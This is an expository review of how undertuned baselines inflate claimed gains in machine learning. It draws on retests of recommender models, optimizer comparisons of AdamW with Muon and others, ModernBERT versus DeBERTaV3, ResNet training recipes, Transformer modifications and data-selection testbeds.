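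Recommendation researchers have been among the most thorough in checking their own field's results. Their main conference added a track for retests in 2020, according to the survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), but the problem has continued. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) searched systematically for recent neural models designed to infer what a user wants. They found 13 papers that met their criteria and could run the code from five. Each of the five models was less accurate than at least one older, simpler method.

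The models in the original papers describe each user and product with a list of numbers. Most of the papers fixed the length of that list at 32, 50 or 64 for the baselines, in one case explicitly "for a fair comparison". The best length differs between methods, so a common length can put some at a disadvantage even though it looks fair. The papers also included few traditional methods. One such method is ItemKNN, which recommends products similar to those the user has already chosen. On data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, its top 20 recommendations contained 23.5% of the places held back for testing, compared with 18.9% for DCCF, a neural model from 2023.

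Another of the five, a 2020 model called DGCF, shows how easily a retest can make a newer model look weaker by using poor settings. With the settings its authors supplied, DGCF found 13.3% of the Gowalla places, far below the 17.9% in its paper. With settings that other researchers had found by tuning, it reached about 17.3%, which cut its gap to the best simple method, at 18.3%, from 5 points to 1. Several of the five models are graph networks, but Shehzad and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about that whole family. They cite another retest in which graph networks outperformed extensively tuned traditional methods.

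Differences in software also make methods harder to compare. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) reports that popular evaluation packages can give significantly different scores for the same recommendation algorithm with matching settings. The variation from the packages' defaults is sometimes larger than the improvement a paper claims.

In time-series forecasting, which predicts quantities such as electricity demand, *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticizes researchers for claiming superiority based on marginal reductions in error on a few fixed datasets. Tuning can easily change the error by more than that. *CometNet* (2025) introduces a new forecasting model and tests how tuning affects its rivals. As the researchers widened the network of one rival, TimeMixer++, its error fell from 0.628 to 0.474, while CometNet's stayed between 0.391 and 0.396. This tuning cut CometNet's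 lead from 0.23 at the smallest width to 0.08.

CometNet is a useful counterexample because it kept its lead over TimeMixer++. But TimeMixer++ did best at the largest width tested, and its error dropped sharply at the last increase, so a still wider version might have closed more of the gap. When the best setting is at the edge of the range tested, the search probably stopped too early.

Multimodal learning combines several kinds of data, such as a patient's X-ray and laboratory results. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) rebuilt 19 multimodal methods and compared them on nine datasets with a simple Transformer that takes in all the data together. They left out models that combine images and text. By their count, none of the original papers had tuned hyperparameters systematically, and the 82% that included baselines using only one kind of data had tuned those baselines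 less than the new method. In the retest, the most promising method had a 30% probability of beating the simple Transformer by more than 1%, and a 67% probability of being practically equal to it.

Rheude and colleagues found problems besides unequal tuning in the evaluation of AUG, a 2025 method tested on video and audio recordings of actors. The original study included the same actors in the training and test data and used the test set to choose among models. When Rheude and colleagues used different actors for training and testing and tuned each method, the simple Transformer matched or beat AUG. Because they made both corrections, the result does not show how much of AUG's lead came from tuning.

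### Objections to the retests

Comparing methods at their best settings ignores how much searching it took to find those settings. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) argue that needing little tuning is a merit, because few users have the resources for a long search. They propose comparing optimizers by the result a user can expect from a given number of trials. To estimate this, they train with many random settings, draw a sample of the chosen size from the results, keep the best one, and average over many draws. This is the best-of-*n* calculation again, with measured scores instead of a bell curve.

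For example, suppose a fussy method scores 85 with one setting in twenty and 75 with the rest, while a forgiving one scores 82 with half of its settings and 78 with the other half. The expected best scores are:

| Trials | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fussy method | 75.5 | 77.3 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Forgiving method | 80.0 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

The method that is less sensitive to tuning is the better choice for anyone who can't run at least 24 trials. A retest that reports only the peak scores, 85 and 82, would not show this.

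The objection is sound, but it gives the LoRA variants little support. In the Gemma experiment with a batch size of 64, LoRA came within about a tenth of the top accuracy at 3 of the 12 learning rates tested. PiSSA did so at 4 and the other three variants at 3 each, so none was much easier to tune than LoRA. PiSSA was somewhat more tolerant on Llama-2-7B, where it still worked on both mathematics and programming at a high learning rate that made each of the other methods fail on at least one of the two. LoRA-GA's 11-point lead, however, occurs at a learning rate that no informed user of LoRA would choose. Most of these papers also claimed higher accuracy rather than easier tuning.

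Another objection is that old methods have already had years of tuning by other people. Giving each method 50 new trials does not equalize the total, because the community has already found the region where the old method works. Good defaults are valuable. In the experiment by Anand and colleagues, everyone who began with the default values for the optional settings ended with an accuracy above 50%, while the average over all participants was 55.9% with a standard deviation of 26.3 points. Teja S and colleagues treat such knowledge as part of a method and ask inventors to publish sensible ranges with it. That approach is reasonable for users, who can use the knowledge without repeating the tuning, but it may understate what a new method could do after a few years of use.

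The retests differ in how well they guard against this bias. Rheude and colleagues tuned their simple Transformer first and started tuning the other models from its settings, which they admit may have favoured it. As a check, they tuned one rival from scratch, and the conclusions did not change. Lee and colleagues searched a wide range of learning rates but fixed other settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and which matrices to adapt, and different choices might suit some variants better. Unequal tuning can also favour the newer method, as it probably did for the recurrent highway network, whose inventors had tuned it more than anyone had tuned the LSTM. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) calls for giving a baseline the same attention as the new method, whether the tuning is manual or automatic, but it is much harder to equalise the attention each method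 received in the past.

Researchers who retest a line of published work also have an incentive to overturn it, because that attracts more notice than confirming it. They can easily find no difference between methods, since few seeds, small models and easy tasks all make methods look alike. They also choose which methods to include, and Rheude and colleagues concede that they could not entirely rule out bias in that choice. Shehzad and colleagues tuned each simple method with 35 to 50 trials but mostly ran the neural models with the settings their authors had chosen. They also compared each neural model with several simple ones, which gave the simple methods several chances to win.

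These worries apply more to a low score for the new method than to a high score for the old one. A careless or hostile retester can easily make a good method fail by choosing a bad learning rate or introducing a bug. It is much harder to inflate an old method's score without letting test data leak into training or tuning. A retest is therefore strongest when the old method beats the new method's published score on the same data. The LSTM did this on Penn Treebank, and ItemKNN did it on Gowalla, where DCCF's published score was 18.7%. The multimodal retest gives weaker evidence because it depends on how well Rheude and colleagues rebuilt and tuned 19 methods that others designed.

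## Optimizers: claimed speedups against a tuned baseline

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and dozens of papers on faster training have used it as the baseline. Many claim that a new optimizer reaches the same loss with half the training. When researchers tuned AdamW as carefully as the new optimizers, most of that advantage disappeared. Optimizers that treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers kept a smaller advantage.

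### AdamW and Muon

Let *g*ₜ be the gradient at training step *t*, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts η*g*ₜ from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

*m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

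Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it then updates the parameter *w*:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*m*ₜ / (√*v*ₜ + ε) − ηλ*w*ₜ

The average *m* smooths out differences between batches. Dividing by √*v* makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and λ sets its strength.

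Muon, introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices. Any matrix *M* can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly *M* acts in each of several perpendicular directions. Muon averages a weight matrix's gradients over time and replaces that average with its *UV*ᵀ, which acts equally strongly in every direction. Five rounds of matrix multiplication approximate *UV*ᵀ well enough. The word embeddings and the output layer still use AdamW.

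For example, take a gradient with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is three times as strong in one direction as in the other. On the first step, AdamW divides each entry by its own size. This gives an update with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which moves the weights only in the stronger direction. Muon gives an update with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which moves the weights equally in both directions. Shampoo, SOAP and Kron are other matrix-based optimizers.

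### When one optimizer can imitate another

The outcome of some optimizer comparisons can be known in advance because certain optimizers contain others as special cases, as Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*. Adam, which is AdamW without its separate weight decay, contains SGD with momentum, which follows a running average of the gradient, *m*. If ε is very large, √*v* has little effect, and Adam's step becomes (η/ε)*m*. Raising η in proportion to ε then reproduces SGD with momentum arbitrarily closely.

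Adam can reproduce momentum with the right settings, so it can't do worse if both are fully tuned. If it does, the search must have missed or excluded those settings. A 2017 study found Adam less accurate than SGD on every task it tried, but it tuned only the learning rate and its decay. Choi and colleagues tuned all the hyperparameters, including ε, and gave each optimizer its own search range. In their experiments, a more general optimizer never did worse than one it can reproduce. They concluded that the search space may be the single most important explanation for published rankings.

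The argument is limited in practice because an optimizer with more hyperparameters takes longer to tune. We also can't use the argument to rank AdamW against Muon, since no choice of settings makes either behave like the other.

### Eleven optimizers, tuned one setting at a time

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) is the most thorough test of the claimed speedups. It compares AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

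The tuning procedure changed one hyperparameter at a time. It tested every value on a grid, kept the best if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, then moved on to the next hyperparameter, repeating the cycle until nothing improved. For a model with 300 million parameters, a longer warmup (the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch cut AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That improvement of 0.035 is nearly as large as the gap of 0.040 between AdamW and Muon after tuning.

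Wen and colleagues measured an optimizer's speedup by how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, so a 2× speedup means AdamW would need twice as much. Many papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Raising only the learning rate made AdamW up to 2× faster than it was with the copied recipe, a gain as large as many of the new optimizers claimed. The best rate for Wen and colleagues' smallest model was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 rate. The first version of the paper on MARS, one of the rival optimizers, had also reported that AdamW improved a lot at a higher rate.

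A baseline can also be weak after it has been tuned. The developers of Sophia, another optimizer with a claimed 2× speedup, tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. Wen and colleagues found that this made training unstable at high learning rates, so AdamW's best learning rate in that software was far below its best rate on properly shuffled text. In Wen and colleagues' own setup, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models with under 500 million parameters.

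Against the tuned AdamW, no rival exceeded 1.4×. The matrix-based optimizers did best, at around 1.3× for models up to 520 million parameters, while those that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2×. At 1.2 billion parameters and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, the advantage of even the best fell to about 1.1×. These are the losses on held-out text:

| Parameters | AdamW, 1× Chinchilla | Muon, 1× Chinchilla | AdamW, 8× Chinchilla | Muon, 8× Chinchilla |
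|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.529 | 3.464 | 3.262 | 3.240 |
| 520 million | 3.110 | 3.073 | 2.913 | 2.900 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.905 | 2.886 | 2.752 | 2.748 |

The last gap is only 0.004, barely above the 0.003 improvement that Wen and colleagues required before accepting a new setting. Doubling AdamW's training text from 4 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio lowered its loss by 0.035, so training on roughly a tenth more text would lower it by about 0.004. NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW that looks ahead along the running average, reached a loss of 2.749, almost the same as Muon's. Muon averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks, slightly below AdamW's 67.2%.

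### Shared settings and unfinished runs

Many comparisons give every optimizer the same weight decay, λ, which is unfair because the best value differs between optimizers. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the best λ was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so an optimizer that works best with a sixth of AdamW's learning rate needs six times AdamW's λ to shrink the weights by the same fraction.

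*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a modified form of weight decay for Muon. When the researchers tuned the product ηλ as carefully for ordinary Muon as for the modified version, about 90% of the gain disappeared in small models. The remaining gain was consistent, and it grew from about 10% to 21% of the gain measured before this tuning as the models became eight times larger.

A shared learning rate can also make comparisons between optimizers misleading, as it did with LoRA. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2026) compared optimizers on the much simpler problem of writing one matrix as a product of two others. The best learning rates for different optimizers typically differed by a factor of 30 to 1,000. When each optimizer was tuned separately, Muon's reported advantage disappeared, except when the matrices could not contain negative numbers.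 Results on such small problems are weak evidence of how Muon performs on language models.

Stopping early can also change the ranking. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards zero as a run ends. While the rate is high, differences between batches add noise to the parameters, which raises the loss. Lowering the rate removes much of this noise. Suppose optimizer A has a loss of 3.10 before the rate falls and optimizer B has 3.13. If the final phase lowers A's loss by 0.10 and B's by 0.15, B finishes ahead, with a loss of 2.98 against A's 3.00.

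Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times as the learning rate decayed. They suspect that comparing optimizers before the decay had finished inflated one of the best-known results for Muon, a 2× speedup reported by the team behind the Kimi language models. That result came partly from runs whose learning rate had not fully decayed, and the team had also used a low learning rate for AdamW.

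### A benchmark that ranked Muon lower

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar comparison at about the same time, training 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They agree with Wen and colleagues that weight decay and a sufficiently low final learning rate are essential. But at 720 million parameters, the clear leaders were AdEMAMix and MARS, neither of which is matrix-based, with Muon behind. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS adjusts each gradient to reduce noise.

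Some of the disagreement is about which version of Muon to test. The original applied no weight decay to the matrices, and Semenov and colleagues found that it did much worse than D-Muon, which applies it. Wen and colleagues also used weight decay, so D-Muon is the fair version to compare with theirs. It performed consistently in the benchmark by Semenov and colleagues but still did not rank first.

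Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size explains most of the remaining difference between the two studies. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour methods built to average out noise. But Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens for their 720-million-parameter models, so batch size can't be the whole explanation for those runs. Wen and colleagues point to learning rates there, which were 0.001 to 0.002 in Semenov's benchmark and 0.004 to 0.008 in their own.

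A learning-rate sweep in the benchmark by Semenov and colleagues supports the second explanation. Of the five rates they tried on their smallest model, D-Muon and SOAP did best at the highest, 0.002. The best rate for both may be higher still, in which case the benchmark understates their performance.

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested whether batch size alone can change a ranking. They trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens and retuned five optimizers at every batch size. SOAP was best with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon beat Shampoo at 512,000 tokens and lost to it at 2 million. They also proved, for a simplified loss, that two perfectly tuned optimizers can swap places as the batch grows. The study left out AdEMAMix and MARS, so it shows that the proposed explanation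 is possible but not that it accounts for this disagreement. It is also not an independent check, because Wen is the lead author of the larger comparison.

### One setting for nine tasks

The AlgoPerf competition times how long each training method takes to reach a target score on fixed hardware, and its tasks are not limited to language. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports the first round, which had 18 submissions. A version of Shampoo won the contest that allowed tuning for each task. The contest without such tuning went to Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the falling learning rate with an average over past parameters.

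Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues reran the contest without tuning in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026). Each of the 13 submissions had to use one configuration for nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, and the best Muon entry came sixth.

The second-placed entry nominally used AdEMAMix, but its slower average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, while the tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000. The slower average therefore had little effect, and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slower average came twelfth. AdEMAMix includes AdamW as a special case, so by the argument of Choi and colleagues, the twelfth place shows that AdEMAMix's best settings are hard to find, not that it is a worse optimizer than AdamW.

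Muon's sixth place has a similar explanation. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of four optimizers and scored them by speed. Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51 with the best configuration for each task, but Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99 with one configuration for all nine tasks. Muon gained the most from tuning for each task, so a contest that forbids tuning puts it at a disadvantage.

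The two Muon entries also differed in software. Sharing the matrix calculations among the GPUs raised Muon's score by 0.017 with one set of hyperparameters and by 0.040 with another, so the gain depended on the hyperparameters. Changing the hyperparameters added 0.109, more than sharing the calculations did in either case.

### Muon at larger scale

The most disputed result of Wen and colleagues is the fall in speedup to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned fully only up to 520 million parameters and mostly extrapolated the settings for the largest models. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion found that its extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, but the other optimizers had no such check. SOAP's results suggest that the extrapolation sometimes failed. At 1.2 billion parameters, its loss was 0.035 higher than AdamW's at the Chinchilla ratio but lower than AdamW's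 at two, four and eight times that ratio.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that poor extrapolation of hyperparameters caused the decline. They derived rules for changing each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay as a network grows. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo remained about 1.4× faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the hyperparameters were scaled incorrectly, this advantage quickly vanished. Small errors matter because loss falls very slowly as computing power increases. If loss is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is computing power, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 0.02/0.05 = 40% change in *C*.

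Training length explains part of the disagreement. The 1.1× figure comes from runs at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, while Qiu and colleagues trained for about the compute-optimal length. At the Chinchilla ratio, the losses in the table imply a Muon speedup of roughly 1.2× for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which narrows the gap to 1.4×.

Wen and colleagues also fitted curves that predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The predicted difference is only 0.002, less than the typical error of either fit, and Muon has since had the lower loss in larger runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports this result for a model with 30 billion parameters (about 3 billion active at a time) trained on 3 trillion tokens. Muon also had a lower loss than AdamW on a 72-billion-parameter model. These runs show that Muon still works well at that scale, but neither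 comparison measures its speedup over a freshly tuned AdamW. The 30-billion-parameter comparison reused the original AdamW run, and the 72-billion-parameter comparison used batches twice as large for Muon.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) estimates that Muon needs 1.55× less computing power on smaller models. The gain stayed nearly constant as computing power grew. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) suggests caution about the largest models, because Muon's five-round approximation should become inaccurate in some of their late layers. More rounds or better coefficients would fix this.

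Most of these speedups are measured in text or arithmetic, not time, and Muon's steps take longer than AdamW's. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), image and video generators of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters reached a lower loss with Muon after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on small language and vision models. Muon won all 20 comparisons given equal data, but given equal training time, it won only on vision and AdamW won on language. The study used a basic version of Muon, and the optimizer's computations took up more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that cut Muon's overhead to under 10%, so much of this extra time may be avoidable.

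Variants of AdamW have not shown their claimed 2× speedups against a tuned baseline. Matrix-based optimizers have kept a real advantage, most likely between 1.1× and 1.5× for a given loss on language models of up to about a billion parameters. A team with a well-tuned AdamW recipe will save less time than this unless it has an efficient implementation of the new optimizer and can tune it as well.

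## New architectures, better training recipes and different data

A new architecture, like a new optimizer, can beat a baseline just because the baseline was undertuned. Its developers often also give it an advantage by training it on newer or larger datasets. If they keep that data private, outsiders can't train the old network on it, but they can train the new network on the old network's data.

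### ModernBERT on an older model's data

ModernBERT is a 2024 update of BERT for tasks such as classification and search. Its developers reported higher scores than DeBERTaV3, the previous leader among such models, but gave few details of their training text. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, therefore trained a French ModernBERT on the public text used to train CamemBERTaV2, a French DeBERTaV3. They included a French RoBERTa trained on the same text, tuned the fine-tuning settings for every model and averaged five runs for each score.

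| Task | RoBERTa design | DeBERTaV3 design | ModernBERT design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 91.99 | 93.40 | 92.03 |
| Question answering | 80.39 | 83.04 | 81.34 |
| Product reviews | 95.07 | 95.63 | 95.18 |
| Paraphrases | 92.00 | 93.06 | 92.79 |
| Sentence pairs | 81.75 | 84.82 | 83.28 |

The DeBERTaV3 design led on all five tasks, although its lead on paraphrases is small enough to be due to chance. It trained on only 275 billion tokens, one pass over the collection, while ModernBERT trained on a trillion. Antoun and colleagues later trained ModernBERT on another 250 billion tokens to prepare it for longer texts, and its question-answering score rose only to 81.68.

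ModernBERT processed roughly 7.5 times as many tokens per GPU hour in training as the DeBERTaV3 model. It took about 1,300 GPU hours for a trillion tokens, while DeBERTaV3 took about 2,700 for 275 billion. Part of that speed comes from software, such as a more efficient way of computing attention, which nobody had yet added to DeBERTa. The difference in speed therefore can't be credited to architecture alone, and neither could the original difference in accuracy, because the models were trained on different data.

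ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 also have different training objectives, even when they are trained on the same data. ModernBERT is trained to predict the 30% of tokens that are hidden. In DeBERTaV3's training, a small helper network fills the gaps with plausible words, and the main network predicts whether each token is original or a replacement. The main network therefore learns from every token, which may explain much of DeBERTaV3's efficiency. Training a ModernBERT with DeBERTaV3's objective would separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture, but Antoun and colleagues did not do this.

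The result makes data a likely source of ModernBERT's published lead but does not prove it, because the published comparison was in English and Antoun and colleagues pretrained each design only once on the shared text. ModernBERT still beat the RoBERTa design on every task, though only barely on names and reviews, so its changes had some value.

### Old image networks with new recipes

Computer vision researchers had been through a longer version of this dispute. For most of the 2010s, the best image classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. The best known is ResNet, from 2015, whose versions are named for their number of layers (ResNet-50 has 50). The vision transformer, from 2020, instead cuts the picture into patches and relies on attention, which lets each patch draw on every other patch. Transformers soon overtook ResNets on ImageNet, and many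 researchers credited attention. But the transformers were also trained with newer recipes, and papers often compared them with ResNets trained in the old way.

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) updated a ResNet-200 one step at a time. Newer training methods alone raised its ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small changes to the network then raised it to 83.4%. Training methods account for about three quarters of the gain, at least when applied before the network changes.

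The effects attributed to individual steps are much less reliable. Training for 350 passes over the images instead of 90 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, because the network overfitted without the extra regularisation that later steps added. Adding dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and reducing the weight decay straight afterwards raised it by 1.5. In a separate test with the same kinds of regularisation, the lower weight decay raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on images held out from the training set.

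Later that year, in *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the smaller ResNet-50 with new recipes and left its architecture unchanged. A widely used version scored 76.1%. Their best recipe, with 600 passes over the data, stronger image distortions and a different loss and optimizer, reached 80.4%. A 300-pass recipe reached 79.8%. When they repeated the 300-pass recipe with 100 seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points, so the choice of seed can't explain the improvement.

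They also showed that using one recipe for every network doesn't make a comparison fair. They worked hard on separate recipes for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, with the same batch size and 300 passes each. Then they swapped the recipes:

| | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network scores higher than the other under its own recipe. The interaction between network and recipe is 80.4 − 79.6 − 79.2 + 79.9 = 1.5 points, three times the half-point lead that DeiT-S has when each uses its own recipe. On ImageNet-V2, a second set of test photographs, DeiT-S led under both recipes, by 0.2 and 1.3 points. The best ResNet-50 recipe raised ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 82.0%, but a larger vision transformer, ViT-B, scored 80.4% with it, below its published 81.8%.

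Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked how much of a transformer's lead would remain if a convolutional network borrowed everything except attention. They compared ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size that scored 81.3%. Training ResNet-50 with a transformer-style recipe raised its score from 76.1% to 78.8%, closing about half of the 5.2-point gap. Wightman and colleagues' 300-pass recipe would have closed 3.7 points, so the share of the gap explained by training depends on how good the recipe is.

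Liu and colleagues then altered the network itself in small steps. Switching to filters that each handle a single channel and widening the network together added 1.0 point, and removing most of the activation functions added 0.7. Enlarging the filters from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels also added 0.7, but this only made up for the loss from the previous step, which had moved the filters to a narrower part of the network. The finished network, ConvNeXt, scored 82.0% without attention. Other researchers had already studied each of its components separately.

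ConvNeXt's advantage over Swin is weak evidence that its architecture is better, because Liu and colleagues used ImageNet scores to guide ConvNeXt's design and Swin was not redesigned in the same way. The advantage was also small. In their final comparison, ConvNeXt led by 0.8 points for the smallest pair of models and by only 0.1 and 0.3 for the next two pairs. The experiment does show that a convolutional network can match Swin at these sizes, so attention was not necessary for Swin's lead over the old ResNet.

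Many researchers still expected transformers to pull ahead with far more data. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested this with NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, and a private Google collection of about 4 billion labelled images. They kept the architecture and training procedure the same, adjusting only simple settings such as the learning rate. Their largest network took about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips and reached 90.3% on ImageNet, or 90.4% with an addition to the fine-tuning. Published vision transformers had scored 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.45%, and Smith and colleagues estimated that these would need 120,000, 130,000 and 280,000 core-hours, respectively, on the same chips.

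The scores are close, but the comparison is not fully controlled. The transformers had been trained on an earlier 3-billion-image version of the collection, and Smith and colleagues took their scores from the original papers. They had also optimised NFNet for this generation of chips, and it runs less efficiently on others. Models with such similar accuracy on one benchmark may still differ on other tasks. Still, the best NFNet without extra data had scored 86.8%, so pretraining at this scale added several points, while the choice between the two architectures made almost no difference.

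### Changes to the Transformer

In language research, the usual question was which Transformer modification to adopt. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and, in nearly every case, held either the parameter count or the number of operations about equal. They measured pretraining loss and scores on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

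Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly small changes, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, or changes invented in the codebase that Narang and colleagues were using. SwiGLU, a small change to the activation function, cut the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 with almost no loss of speed. The Switch Transformer reached 1.758, but it has 1.1 billion parameters and uses only a fraction of them for each token. The Evolved Transformer, designed through an automated search, finished at 1.863, worse than the baseline.

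The success of changes from the home codebase is suspicious. An idea may depend on unreported details of the software it was developed in, or its inventors may have already adapted it to that software's settings. Narang and colleagues tried to rule out simple mistakes in their new versions by writing to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct.

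The main weakness of Narang and colleagues' design is its fixed hyperparameters, as the experiments on LoRA and optimizers show. They argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. They did tune one method that had performed poorly, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Of 25 configurations, only two beat the first attempt, and the best cut the early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. This was a fair check on one method, but tuning removed more than half of the gap, so it might well close smaller gaps elsewhere in the results.

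Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications. The baseline now included SwiGLU and a simpler normalisation, both of which Narang and colleagues had found helpful and which have become standard in open language models. Zhao and colleagues trained each version with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens, in the same order, and averaged its accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs with different seeds averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

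Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored that far below it and seven fell in between. After a correction for testing 19 methods at once, the only gains still significant were those of Softpick (0.9 points) and HybridNorm (0.7 points). HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with each of three seeds. Softpick's gain is less certain than this suggests, because the correction treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. A test that used three seeds of both Softpick and the baseline gave a *p*-value of 0.0053, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

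Several of the 19 alter attention itself. Normally, a function called softmax turns the relevance scores of the preceding words into weights that add up to 1. These are some of the alternatives on equal data:

| Attention | What changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | sets weak weights to zero | 49.2% |
| Standard softmax | (baseline) | 48.3% |
| Differential | subtracts one set of weights from another | 47.8% |
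| Scalable softmax | adds a learned scaling of the scores | 42.1% |
| Sigmoid | weighs each word separately, with no fixed total | 32.2% |

The last two results would have been hard to predict from pretraining loss, which was only 3.0% above the baseline for scalable softmax and 2.4% above it for sigmoid attention. A comparison based on loss alone would have missed a 16-point drop in accuracy. The drop may also reflect a poor fit with the shared recipe, since nobody tuned the methods separately. Sigmoid attention's inventors had hoped it would help with long texts, but training on sequences of 1,024 tokens could not show such a benefit. Zhao and colleagues left out designs that replace this kind of attention, such as state-space models.

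The larger runs weaken the conclusion in the paper's title. Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters did so again at 3 billion, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though some had shown no clear benefit at the smaller size. The larger baseline had only one seed, so an unlucky run could have inflated all seven gains. But if scores vary as little between seeds as they did at 1.2 billion parameters, luck is an unlikely explanation, and several of these changes do help.

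### Same model, different data

Researchers can also hold the model constant and change the data. DataComp-LM, a testbed from 2024, supplies a large pool of web text and fixed model sizes, training code and benchmarks, and entrants choose which documents to train on. If two entries at the same size get different scores, the choice of documents is the likely cause. The result applies only to that setup, since a larger model or a longer run may favour a different selection.

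Researchers use the same design to choose filters. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes training one model for each filter setting, ranking the models on every benchmark in every language, and averaging the ranks. Averaging ranks instead of scores keeps a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the result, but it hides the size of the differences. A filter that comes first on every benchmark by 0.1 points gets the same average rank as one that comes first by 5 points.

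Comparisons of training data also need to control for the amount of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a small classifier to score documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, and by default keeps the top 10%. It measures that share in tokens rather than documents, because otherwise a filter that prefers long documents would supply more text and might perform better for that reason alone.

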